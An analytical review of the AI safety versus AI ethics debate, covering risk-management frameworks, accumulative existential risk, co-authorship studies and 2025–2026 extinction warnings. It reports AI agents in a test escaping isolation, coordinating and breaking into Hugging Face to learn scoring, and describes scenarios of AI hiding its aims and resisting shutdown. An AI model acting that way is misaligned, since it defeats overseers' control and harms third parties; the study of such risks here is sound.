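In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone split the labels "near-term" and "long-term" into four dimensions, but few people used these dimensions in the arguments of spring 2023. That summer, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggested in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the debate borrow from risk management, a field that routinely deals with different kinds of risk.

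Risk managers often place risks on a grid by likelihood and impact, meaning how much damage or benefit an event would bring. Sætra and Danaher drew a rough grid for AI, marking human extinction from runaway AI as unlikely but with a very high impact, and bias as extremely likely with a lower impact. They stressed that a proper assessment might move either one.

The grid comes with two principles. Proportionality means the effort spent on a risk should match its level, and alignment means the responses to different risks should fit together. Sætra and Danaher compared AI to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business has a future. Competent managers would plan for both. Accepting that a risk is real doesn't commit anyone to fighting it. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity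 that causes it. The pause letter asked companies to stop, but a government could instead acknowledge the risk of extinction and tolerate it for now.

Using the grid would make some arguments clearer without settling them. People who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about how likely it is, and they could record their estimates in the grid but not use it to work them out. Calling extinction unlikely already takes a side against Yudkowsky, who thought it close to certain.

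Sætra and Danaher also expected some critics to refuse to fill in the grid. They therefore separated judging a risk from the politics of risk, which concerns who gains when people discuss the risk and which futures that discussion makes seem acceptable. Emily Bender had said that people who warn of extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Critics who hold such views will not want the grid to present extinction as a respectable concern alongside others. Sætra and Danaher thought these critics might at most accept a truce on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

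The separation helps explain why many exchanges in 2023 made no progress. Huw Price was judging the risk itself, while Meredith Whittaker was mostly objecting to how talk of it affects regulation, so both could be right.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that AI dangers affect each other and that a series of ordinary harms could end in an existential catastrophe. A risk grid lists each danger separately, so it doesn't show these interactions.

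She called the usual view the decisive hypothesis. On this view, existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal and overpowers everyone. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compared this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

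The mechanism has four steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause local damage, such as lost jobs, fake news or stolen data.
2. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. The problems feed each other. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
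4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Past some threshold, even a "modest perturbation" can set off failures that spread from one system to the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust what they read, so governments struggle to restore order or work together. AI systems in hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

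If this is right, misinformation and unemployment matter even to someone who cares only about extinction. It would also change the kind of oversight governments should set up. Kasirzadeh thought that preventing the decisive route required central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons. Preventing the accumulative route required many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She wanted both kinds of oversight, and equal research attention for each route.

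Other writers soon used the idea of "accumulative risk" to argue for their own priorities. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argued that safety researchers should study jobs because shrinking shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and eventually help cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan also adopted the term.

### Objections to the slow route

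Kasirzadeh answered two objections herself. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replied that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is also a poor example of lasting collapse, because societies recovered from it.

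The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh saw this complexity as a strength, because the real world is complex too, and called for monitoring and computer simulations. But she left open where the dangerous thresholds lie and how to calculate the odds of crossing them. She concluded that there was "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That is true, but mostly because nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely either route is.

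Her scenario also fits the theory poorly. Under the theory, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore supports a smaller claim, that AI's everyday harms could leave people less able to cope with a major attack.

Kasirzadeh acknowledged that the theory does not imply that every short-term harm leads to catastrophe. Discriminatory profiling is in the background of the 2040 scenario, but it has no distinct role in the collapse after the power fails. A government that relied on this argument alone might spend heavily on cybersecurity and do nothing about biased hiring software. The stronger reason to fix that software is that it treats people unfairly now.

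Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that people in these scenarios hardly fight back, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. In his reading, Kasirzadeh included feedback that makes the dangers worse but none that holds them in check, so society slides towards disaster. He called this technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

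He overstated this slightly. Citizens in Kasirzadeh's 2040 story do resist surveillance, though they only provoke more of it, and she allowed for temporary recoveries. But his main point is sound, since the story largely leaves out corrections like California's law on companion chatbots, which legislators passed after bereaved parents sued.

Jedlička argued that the expectation of a long-term danger could itself cause short-term upheaval. He proposed the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, which could happen before such AI exists. He compared it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

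*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) described another slow route, one that does not end in a crash. As AI outperforms people at work, in culture and in government, institutions need people less and gradually stop serving them. Jedlička made the same objection to this scenario. The general idea predates the quarrel. Kulveit and colleagues quoted Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on superintelligence, who wrote in 2002 that humanity's potential might erode slowly, and that "near-term choices" could decide whether it did. Public debate mostly ignored this kind of gradual existential risk.

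More recently, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, applied the term "accumulative" to harm that builds up through repeated use, but left out the idea of a collapse. They imagined someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer might be sympathetic and break no rule, so a company that tests answers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over several weeks, though, the answers could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

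Li and colleagues argued that such harms get less attention than catastrophes because they lack a dramatic moment, are hard to attribute to the chatbot, and can only be measured by following people for a long time. They did not claim that these harms are as severe as extinction or that repeated use is usually harmful, and they cited evidence that AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness. Their version is easier to test than Kasirzadeh's because researchers can follow a group of users for a year but cannot run repeated trials on a whole civilisation.

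### Who wrote papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, which suggests that researchers mostly were not acting on these proposals and that the proposals therefore matter less. But the figure depends heavily on how the study sorted people.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They scored each paper by the share of its matched terms that were safety terms. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics and anything between meant mixed. They scored each author on that author's pooled papers, then calculated homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join two people of the same type.

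Keywords were an imprecise way to classify papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keyword lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and it agreed with two human annotators on more than 90% of a sample. This solved much of the problem, but the labels "safety" and "ethics" still came from counting words, and the safety list included ordinary terms such as "testing" and "validation". A paper about testing a hiring tool for gender bias could therefore count as mixed.

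About half the people in the network were mixed authors, so it is unclear how 83.1% of ties could stay within one camp. The separate figures were lower, at 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. All three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two camps, because a tie between camps counts once in the total but against both sides. Mixed authors must then have been left out or assigned to a camp. On the same assumption, random pairing would keep about 51% of ties within a camp. The separation is real, but it should be measured against that 51% rather than against zero.

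Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges is weaker. Their summary says a few papers account for most of the bridging connections, but their detailed results count authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network however its members are labelled, so their importance is little evidence of a split between safety and ethics.

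Chains of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But they linked only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

### Who engaged with whose ideas

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treated each other's arguments in their papers, since people can share ideas without writing papers together. They sorted papers by origin rather than vocabulary. The ethics group contained 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety group contained 1,780 from an earlier collection and from safety laboratories and researchers.

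They defined four modes using two scales, engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together.

| Mode | Treatment of the other field | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Tries to discredit it | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Does not discuss it in any depth | Low | Low | 3,373 |
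| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes its concerns but avoids the disagreements | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Faces the disagreements and looks for shared problems | High | High | 59 |

Disengaged papers made up 95.4% of the total, excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on both scales, with 3 or more counting as high. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves as a check. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

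The counts of 59 and 32 are therefore approximate. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the model would have had to misjudge a very large number of papers for disengagement not to dominate. But "disengagement" is a loaded word, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described it as a deliberate refusal to engage, and a low score shows only that a paper did not engage with the other field. Someone writing about errors in training data has little reason to discuss the politics of extinction. Even so, 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did refer to the other field, usually in passing.

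The quarrel was thus carried on mostly in open letters, newspapers and social media, while most researchers left it out of their papers. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging ones. These counts may reflect manners as much as opinions, because people who are polite in conference papers can still be rude on Twitter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may have missed arguments on social media and on forums such as LessWrong.

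A survey of 93 researchers by Bo and colleagues also suggests that the camps are less distinct than the public argument implied. Seventy-seven identified with more than one research area, although technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others. Participants broadly agreed that biased decisions and human extinction were both high risks, and that biased decisions were more imminent. Many participants came from a conference meant to bring the fields together, so they were probably more open to the other camp than most researchers.

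### Shared problems and slow convergence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers often worked on the same problems for different reasons. Both groups wanted to know why AI systems produce the answers they do. Ethics researchers wanted explanations that people could use to challenge a decision, while safety researchers wanted to monitor and control the system. Both also doubted that standard tests measured what they were supposed to measure, and worried about weak regulation and undisclosed training data.

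The fields met most directly over whose values an AI system should follow. About a third of the bridging papers, and a similar share of the attacking ones, dealt with moral reasoning or with teaching a system people's preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers for each topic. Bridging papers might use a safety technique to build in a set of values, while attacking papers asked whether anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target.

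Papers rarely connected the two fields on more technical subjects. None of the 59 bridging papers covered making AI systems robust against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Only six of the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field discussed the safety of many AI systems acting together.

The titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers became more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers came to read more like ethics papers. Safety researchers may have been taking up social questions as chatbots spread. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which could make their prose more alike whatever they believe.

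### Whether the two fields should come together

The practical case for bridging the two fields is strongest where one field's solution creates a problem for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made a model more biased against marginalised groups. A team that tested only for toxicity would count such a method as a success. Roytburg and Miller proposed tests that a model could pass only if it both resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and treated groups fairly.

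A Lawfare article also made a political case, arguing that serious regulation was unlikely while its supporters could not agree on why AI was dangerous. It called for oversight at every stage, from design and training to changes made after release, because present and future harms both required it.

The main objection to bridging concerns values. If Gebru and Torres are right about longtermism, working with its supporters would lend them credibility, and a shared research project would not remove the objection. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements cannot be resolved and that a healthy field should preserve them. They also see some use in confrontation, which can expose whose evidence counts, and in disengagement, which can keep researchers' funding out of political fights.

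Safety groups have more money than ethics groups, which makes the partnership unequal. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at the 2026 conference "the safety groups have money and presence", and another participant said that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". The drift of safety papers towards ethics papers could therefore be a bad sign as well as a good one, because researchers in a richer field can adopt a poorer field's vocabulary without changing their own priorities.

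The fields also have different standards of evidence. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) traces arguments in responsible AI to rival views of knowledge, and criticises benchmarks that treat a model as a predictor isolated from the people and institutions around it. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees defended studies with only ten participants against what they called an "obsession with scaling". If the fields merged, one standard would probably replace the other, and some mistakes would become harder to catch. Researchers who relied on interviews might miss a fault that appears once in a million conversations, and those who relied on a benchmark might miss that a hospital's records are misleading.

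These are good reasons not to merge the communities, but weaker reasons not to work together on a particular audit or test. Even the Future of Life Institute and its fiercest critics had both supported watermarking AI-generated content.

Most attempts to reconcile the camps still placed the worst dangers some way off. Sætra and Danaher described runaway AI as a long-term risk, and Kasirzadeh set her collapse scenario in 2040. By 2025, some people who had worked inside AI companies were giving much earlier dates for such dangers.

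## Extinction warnings with near dates, 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could kill almost everyone by 2030. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2027 the company builds AI that writes software better than its best engineers, and uses it to speed up its research. Each generation helps build the next, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. In one ending, the company and the US government press on because China is close behind, and an AI that has been hiding its real aims wipes out humanity. In the other, they slow down and regain control, but a small committee ends up with enormous power, which most writers would also call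 a long-term risk. The forecasters did not treat 2027 as certain, and some expected the key steps to take longer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative that same month in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to change the world about as much, and as gradually, as electricity or the industrial revolution did. They argued that the pace would depend on how quickly people built and adopted useful products, not on how quickly researchers invented new methods. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that people could keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They wanted governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to prevent the spread of powerful models.

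The two accounts disagree most about AI research itself. In *AI 2027*, the danger builds up inside one company before most customers have adopted anything. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking years to buy new software, does not slow down a laboratory that uses its own AI to design the next one. If AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, the gradual account is more plausible even for that research.

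In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were nearly certain that building superintelligence would cause human extinction, but they gave no date because they thought the timing too hard to predict. They argued that companies grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence will want. Many people inside AI companies expected superintelligence soon but thought extinction much less likely.

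On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. The preamble noted that companies aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade. It listed economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and extinction among the concerns, so people could sign out of worry about jobs, freedom or survival.

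The statement also exposed a split among people who feared extinction. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* One camp considered superintelligence inevitable and wanted its own company or country to build it first. The other wanted nobody to race for it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the one-sentence warning of 2023 but did not sign this statement.

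### The summer before the resignation

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without people, and that the industry needed a "brake pedal", Isidore reported in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems designing and training their own successors with little human involvement. Everything else in *AI 2027* depends on this step. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quoted one of the company's engineers, who felt on good days that "nothing I do matters" because the AI did everything better and faster. Anthropic thought slowing down would be good, but feared that a pause might let the least cautious developers catch up.

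In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in was a short-term harm, because existing AI systems carried out a cyberattack on a real company, but it was also a small loss of control, the standard long-term fear. It endangered nobody's life, but people who worried about loss of control no longer had to rely on thought experiments.

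At the end of July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, urged Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. In August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for "extreme caution" and said governments should make international coordination a top priority. These events appear in an AFP report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Pachocki also had a reason to continue, because he thought people might need advanced AI to defend themselves against other AI systems, according to Infostart's *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026).

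### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He had moved because he considered Anthropic more careful.

In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced at length, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also said that senior people sounded calmer in the press than in private.

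He thought OpenAI kept going because many people there had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but kept going because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. In an NPR interview, published by WYSO as *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared this to *The Lord of the Rings*, where a man who wants to use the ring of power for good would end up doing harm.

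The interview also contains his fullest account of the danger. He said that capabilities were growing quickly, that nobody yet knew how to control much smarter systems safely, and that the race might not leave time to find out. A superintelligence might be able to hack any device and do biological research far beyond scientists' abilities. If it did not want people to turn it off, it could take aggressive steps to stop them. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that AI could go rogue without being told to.

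Coxon told CNN that current models could break into systems and perhaps seriously damage infrastructure, but were not intelligent enough to outwit humanity, according to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*. He did not claim that they could cause extinction, but he feared recursive self-improvement, which he thought could begin soon. According to Infostart, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that in the most extreme scenarios, people might lose control by the end of 2027.

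Such a disaster would be both near-term and long-term under the definitions that Prunkl and Whittlestone collected in 2020. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies skip steps. "Whistleblower" is therefore slightly misleading, since he revealed no specific wrongdoing. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stressed that he had not called either company's safety work fake. He considered it inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and thought private companies should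 not make this decision alone.

### More than 10% within a decade

The story grew much larger when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting his own estimate of the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In the same exchange, he called the risk from present models low. Like Coxon, he worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

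Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

The 10% estimate was Hubinger's own, but journalists sometimes attributed it to others. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) attributed it to Coxon, and a summary box beside the AFP report attributed it to Anthropic. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, so their deadlines also differ by about six years.

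Estimates like Hubinger's were not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and the 25% chance Amodei had given in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly". People in the field call such a number p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios suggested that 10% can express enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but that other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

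Hubinger's figure is a million times the very crude limit that Huw Price took from aviation in 2023, so the exact percentage matters less than whether Hubinger had any good basis for a number near that size.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gave a count of 165 million about a week later. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several. But the post also drew wide attention outside X. *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times* both put human extinction in headlines. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country had a federal regulator.

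### The case that the warnings are right

The best argument for believing Coxon and Hubinger holds even if their precise odds are wrong. Companies were already handing much of their research to AI, and they had no proven method for controlling a system that outperformed its makers. Their own safety staff said so. A company would normally stop until it had such a method, but each one expected a rival to continue. If all of this is true, a serious accident could happen without anyone being malicious or unusually careless.

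The people giving these warnings had also seen more than their critics. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened for months, and argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined that company's board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. He expected that "we will permanently lose control of" superintelligence if anyone built it "without more robust alignment", and thought most people could die as a result.

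Their access to unreleased models is a good reason to believe what they say about capabilities, but a weaker reason to believe what they say about extinction, which no model has caused or attempted. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) similarly thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but found some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. The concern of Anthropic's senior staff may also partly reflect whom it hired, since the company attracts people who already fear advanced AI.

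In the Hugging Face break-in, many agents did something harmful that nobody had asked for, because it seemed useful for their task. This supports one important step in the argument. It is a modest version of what Hinton predicted in 2023, when he expected AI systems to discover that more control helps with almost any goal. The break-in does not show that the agents wanted to survive or would have resisted a shutdown, and it offers little evidence for Coxon's claim that the desire to stay switched on is "quite natural" for an advanced system.

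The forecast of very rapid self-improvement also has critics in the industry. Amjad Masad runs the software company Replit, which uses Anthropic's models. He told Olson that he did not consider an "intelligence explosion" as real as Anthropic did and expected bottlenecks that would take years to solve.

### The case that they are marketing

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had been accusing Anthropic of exaggeration for more than a year. In May 2025 he accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but said that people were hyping them beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gaining control of the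 rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

Townhall gave the most developed version of the argument. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that the major companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He also wanted Congress to require transparency and third-party audits. An audit is a fixed cost, which a giant company can absorb far more easily than a start-up can. Legal liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, and the essay did not mention it. Sacks objected that the companies wanted an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel.

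Richard Seymour reached a similar conclusion from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He called the warnings "criti-hype", criticism that makes its target seem more impressive. As Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his reasoning, a technology that might destroy humanity sounds powerful enough to deserve vast investment. The danger becomes a reason to build it faster, because a less careful rival might get there first. Meanwhile, employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even where machines cannot yet replace anyone, and data centres use large amounts of water and energy.

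Seymour also denied that the break-in was a rebellion. He thought the models had done what people set them up to do, because OpenAI had connected them to tools and relaxed their restrictions for the test. He was right that a language model can do damage without a will of its own, and right to direct attention to the company's choices. But nobody had set the agents up to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was a control failure even if the models have no inner life.

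Sacks suggests that someone at Anthropic planned the effect. But Seymour's argument could hold even if every warning is honest, since sincere fear can also attract investors.

### What the warnings cost

Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. Townhall pointed out that *The Wall Street Journal* had published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted, that he had once received a scholarship from a foundation linked to an Anthropic investor, and that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to groups with similar funding. These facts don't show that Anthropic arranged the resignation. People who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper beforehand, as the timing shows he did, and people who worry about AI risk share a few large donors.

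The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The person responsible for aligning its most advanced systems had just written that the company had no plan for aligning them. Townhall reported that Anthropic's filing was expected to list a backlash against AI as a business risk, and the Sanders and Casar bill would have stopped the company's main activity. Any of these could have cost Anthropic more than it gained from having a frightening reputation.

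Anthropic's shares still rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. This fits Jacobin's observation two months earlier that talk of doom had not hurt business. The successful offering makes it hard to argue that the warnings were ruinous, but it does little to show that they were an advertisement. Investors could also see fast-growing sales and very capable products, and nobody knows what price the shares would have fetched without the warnings.

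The regulatory version of the charge has to be tested separately, because a rule can cost a company money and still help it by hurting rivals more. If an annual audit cost $20 million, a trillion-dollar company could easily absorb the expense, but a start-up might have to close. Sacks therefore has a reasonable point about audits, which governments could address by exempting small developers or paying for the audits themselves.

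Townhall estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If a shared limit on capability held the leaders at a fixed level for a year, the others could catch up, and Anthropic and OpenAI would lose the lead they had spent so much to gain. The proposal to slow down is therefore a poor way to build a monopoly, unless the companies could write the limit so that it also held back everyone below them.

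Coxon's proposals also don't fit the theory of regulatory capture well. On NPR he was sceptical of hasty regulation and preferred an agreement in which OpenAI and Anthropic would show each other their safety evidence. That is closer to what Sacks called a cartel, though the two rivals would be agreeing to be more careful, not to raise prices.

The best evidence for the critics is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. A company gives up little by issuing a warning if it has just removed the commitment that would have made it act. This supports Coxon's claim that competition is stronger than fear inside these companies.

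### The case that they are sincere but wrong

After Coxon's resignation, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that commentators either believed the warnings or accused the speakers of lying, and that few considered whether the speakers might be honest but mistaken.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that governments spent far too little on preventing catastrophes, and gave pandemics as the clearest example. Before COVID-19, an international panel had warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and had estimated that most countries could prepare for one or two dollars per person a year. Governments mostly failed to act, and did not spend enough even after the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor thought computer security was even worse, because hardly anyone in the field studies how one failure could spread across the whole internet. They thought Amodei's fear of agents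 taking over the internet was somewhat overstated but deserved serious study.

They disagreed with the safety community about what these dangers imply. They saw AI as amplifying existing weaknesses, so they argued for better public health against biological threats and stronger networks against cyberattacks, and said that making AI models better behaved would not be enough. They rejected the inference from these dangers to superintelligence and extinction, and doubted that louder warnings would produce better policy.

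Most of this position's recommendations are worth following whoever is right about extinction. Better defences against disease, for example, would help whether a terrorist, an accident or a rogue AI caused the outbreak. The position is less reassuring about the scenario Coxon described, because a society can only become resilient to an attacker whose abilities it can roughly anticipate. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no leap to abilities beyond that range is coming. That is also a forecast, and the recent pace of AI research makes it harder to be confident in it.

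They also noticed that the summer's break-ins had produced few headlines, far fewer than one man's resignation. Hacks are constantly in the news, and these had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is easy to picture. They did not think anyone had coordinated the response. Safety researchers were eager to speak and finally had a newsworthy event, and the public was shocked to learn that executives who feared catastrophe were still racing to develop AI.

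This comparison is flawed as evidence that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate dangers, because the break-ins had already failed to attract attention in July and August, before Coxon said anything. He then used the Hugging Face attack as his main example in national interviews, so he probably told many people about it for the first time. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and this episode gives him little reason to change his mind again.

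Marcus was harsher. Although he had signed the pause letter in 2023, he now called extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy and wrote that constant focus on it had made things worse. He still defended Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's career and an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly questioned the claims because they assumed that people who build a technology must know best. Emily Bender made a similar point about who counts as an expert, saying that industry insiders were met with amazement, whether they were enthusiasts or prophets of doom, while outside critics got a small space reserved for sceptics.

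### AI that obeys

Coxon and Hubinger feared machines that stop following orders, but The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that obedient machines are already helping to kill people. Its main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972* magazine in 2024 that early in the war Lavender had produced lists of people to kill. He wrote that the army systematically struck them at home, often at night with their families, and used another system, "Where's Daddy?", to track when they arrived. His sources said that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence.

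If Abraham's account is right, people chose the purpose, accepted the errors and approved the strikes, and nothing malfunctioned in the sense that worries safety researchers. The magazine also cites reports that both the United States and Iran have used Anthropic's models in their war. Solving alignment would not prevent any of this, and a system that does exactly what its operators want would be more useful to an army that wants to commit a crime.

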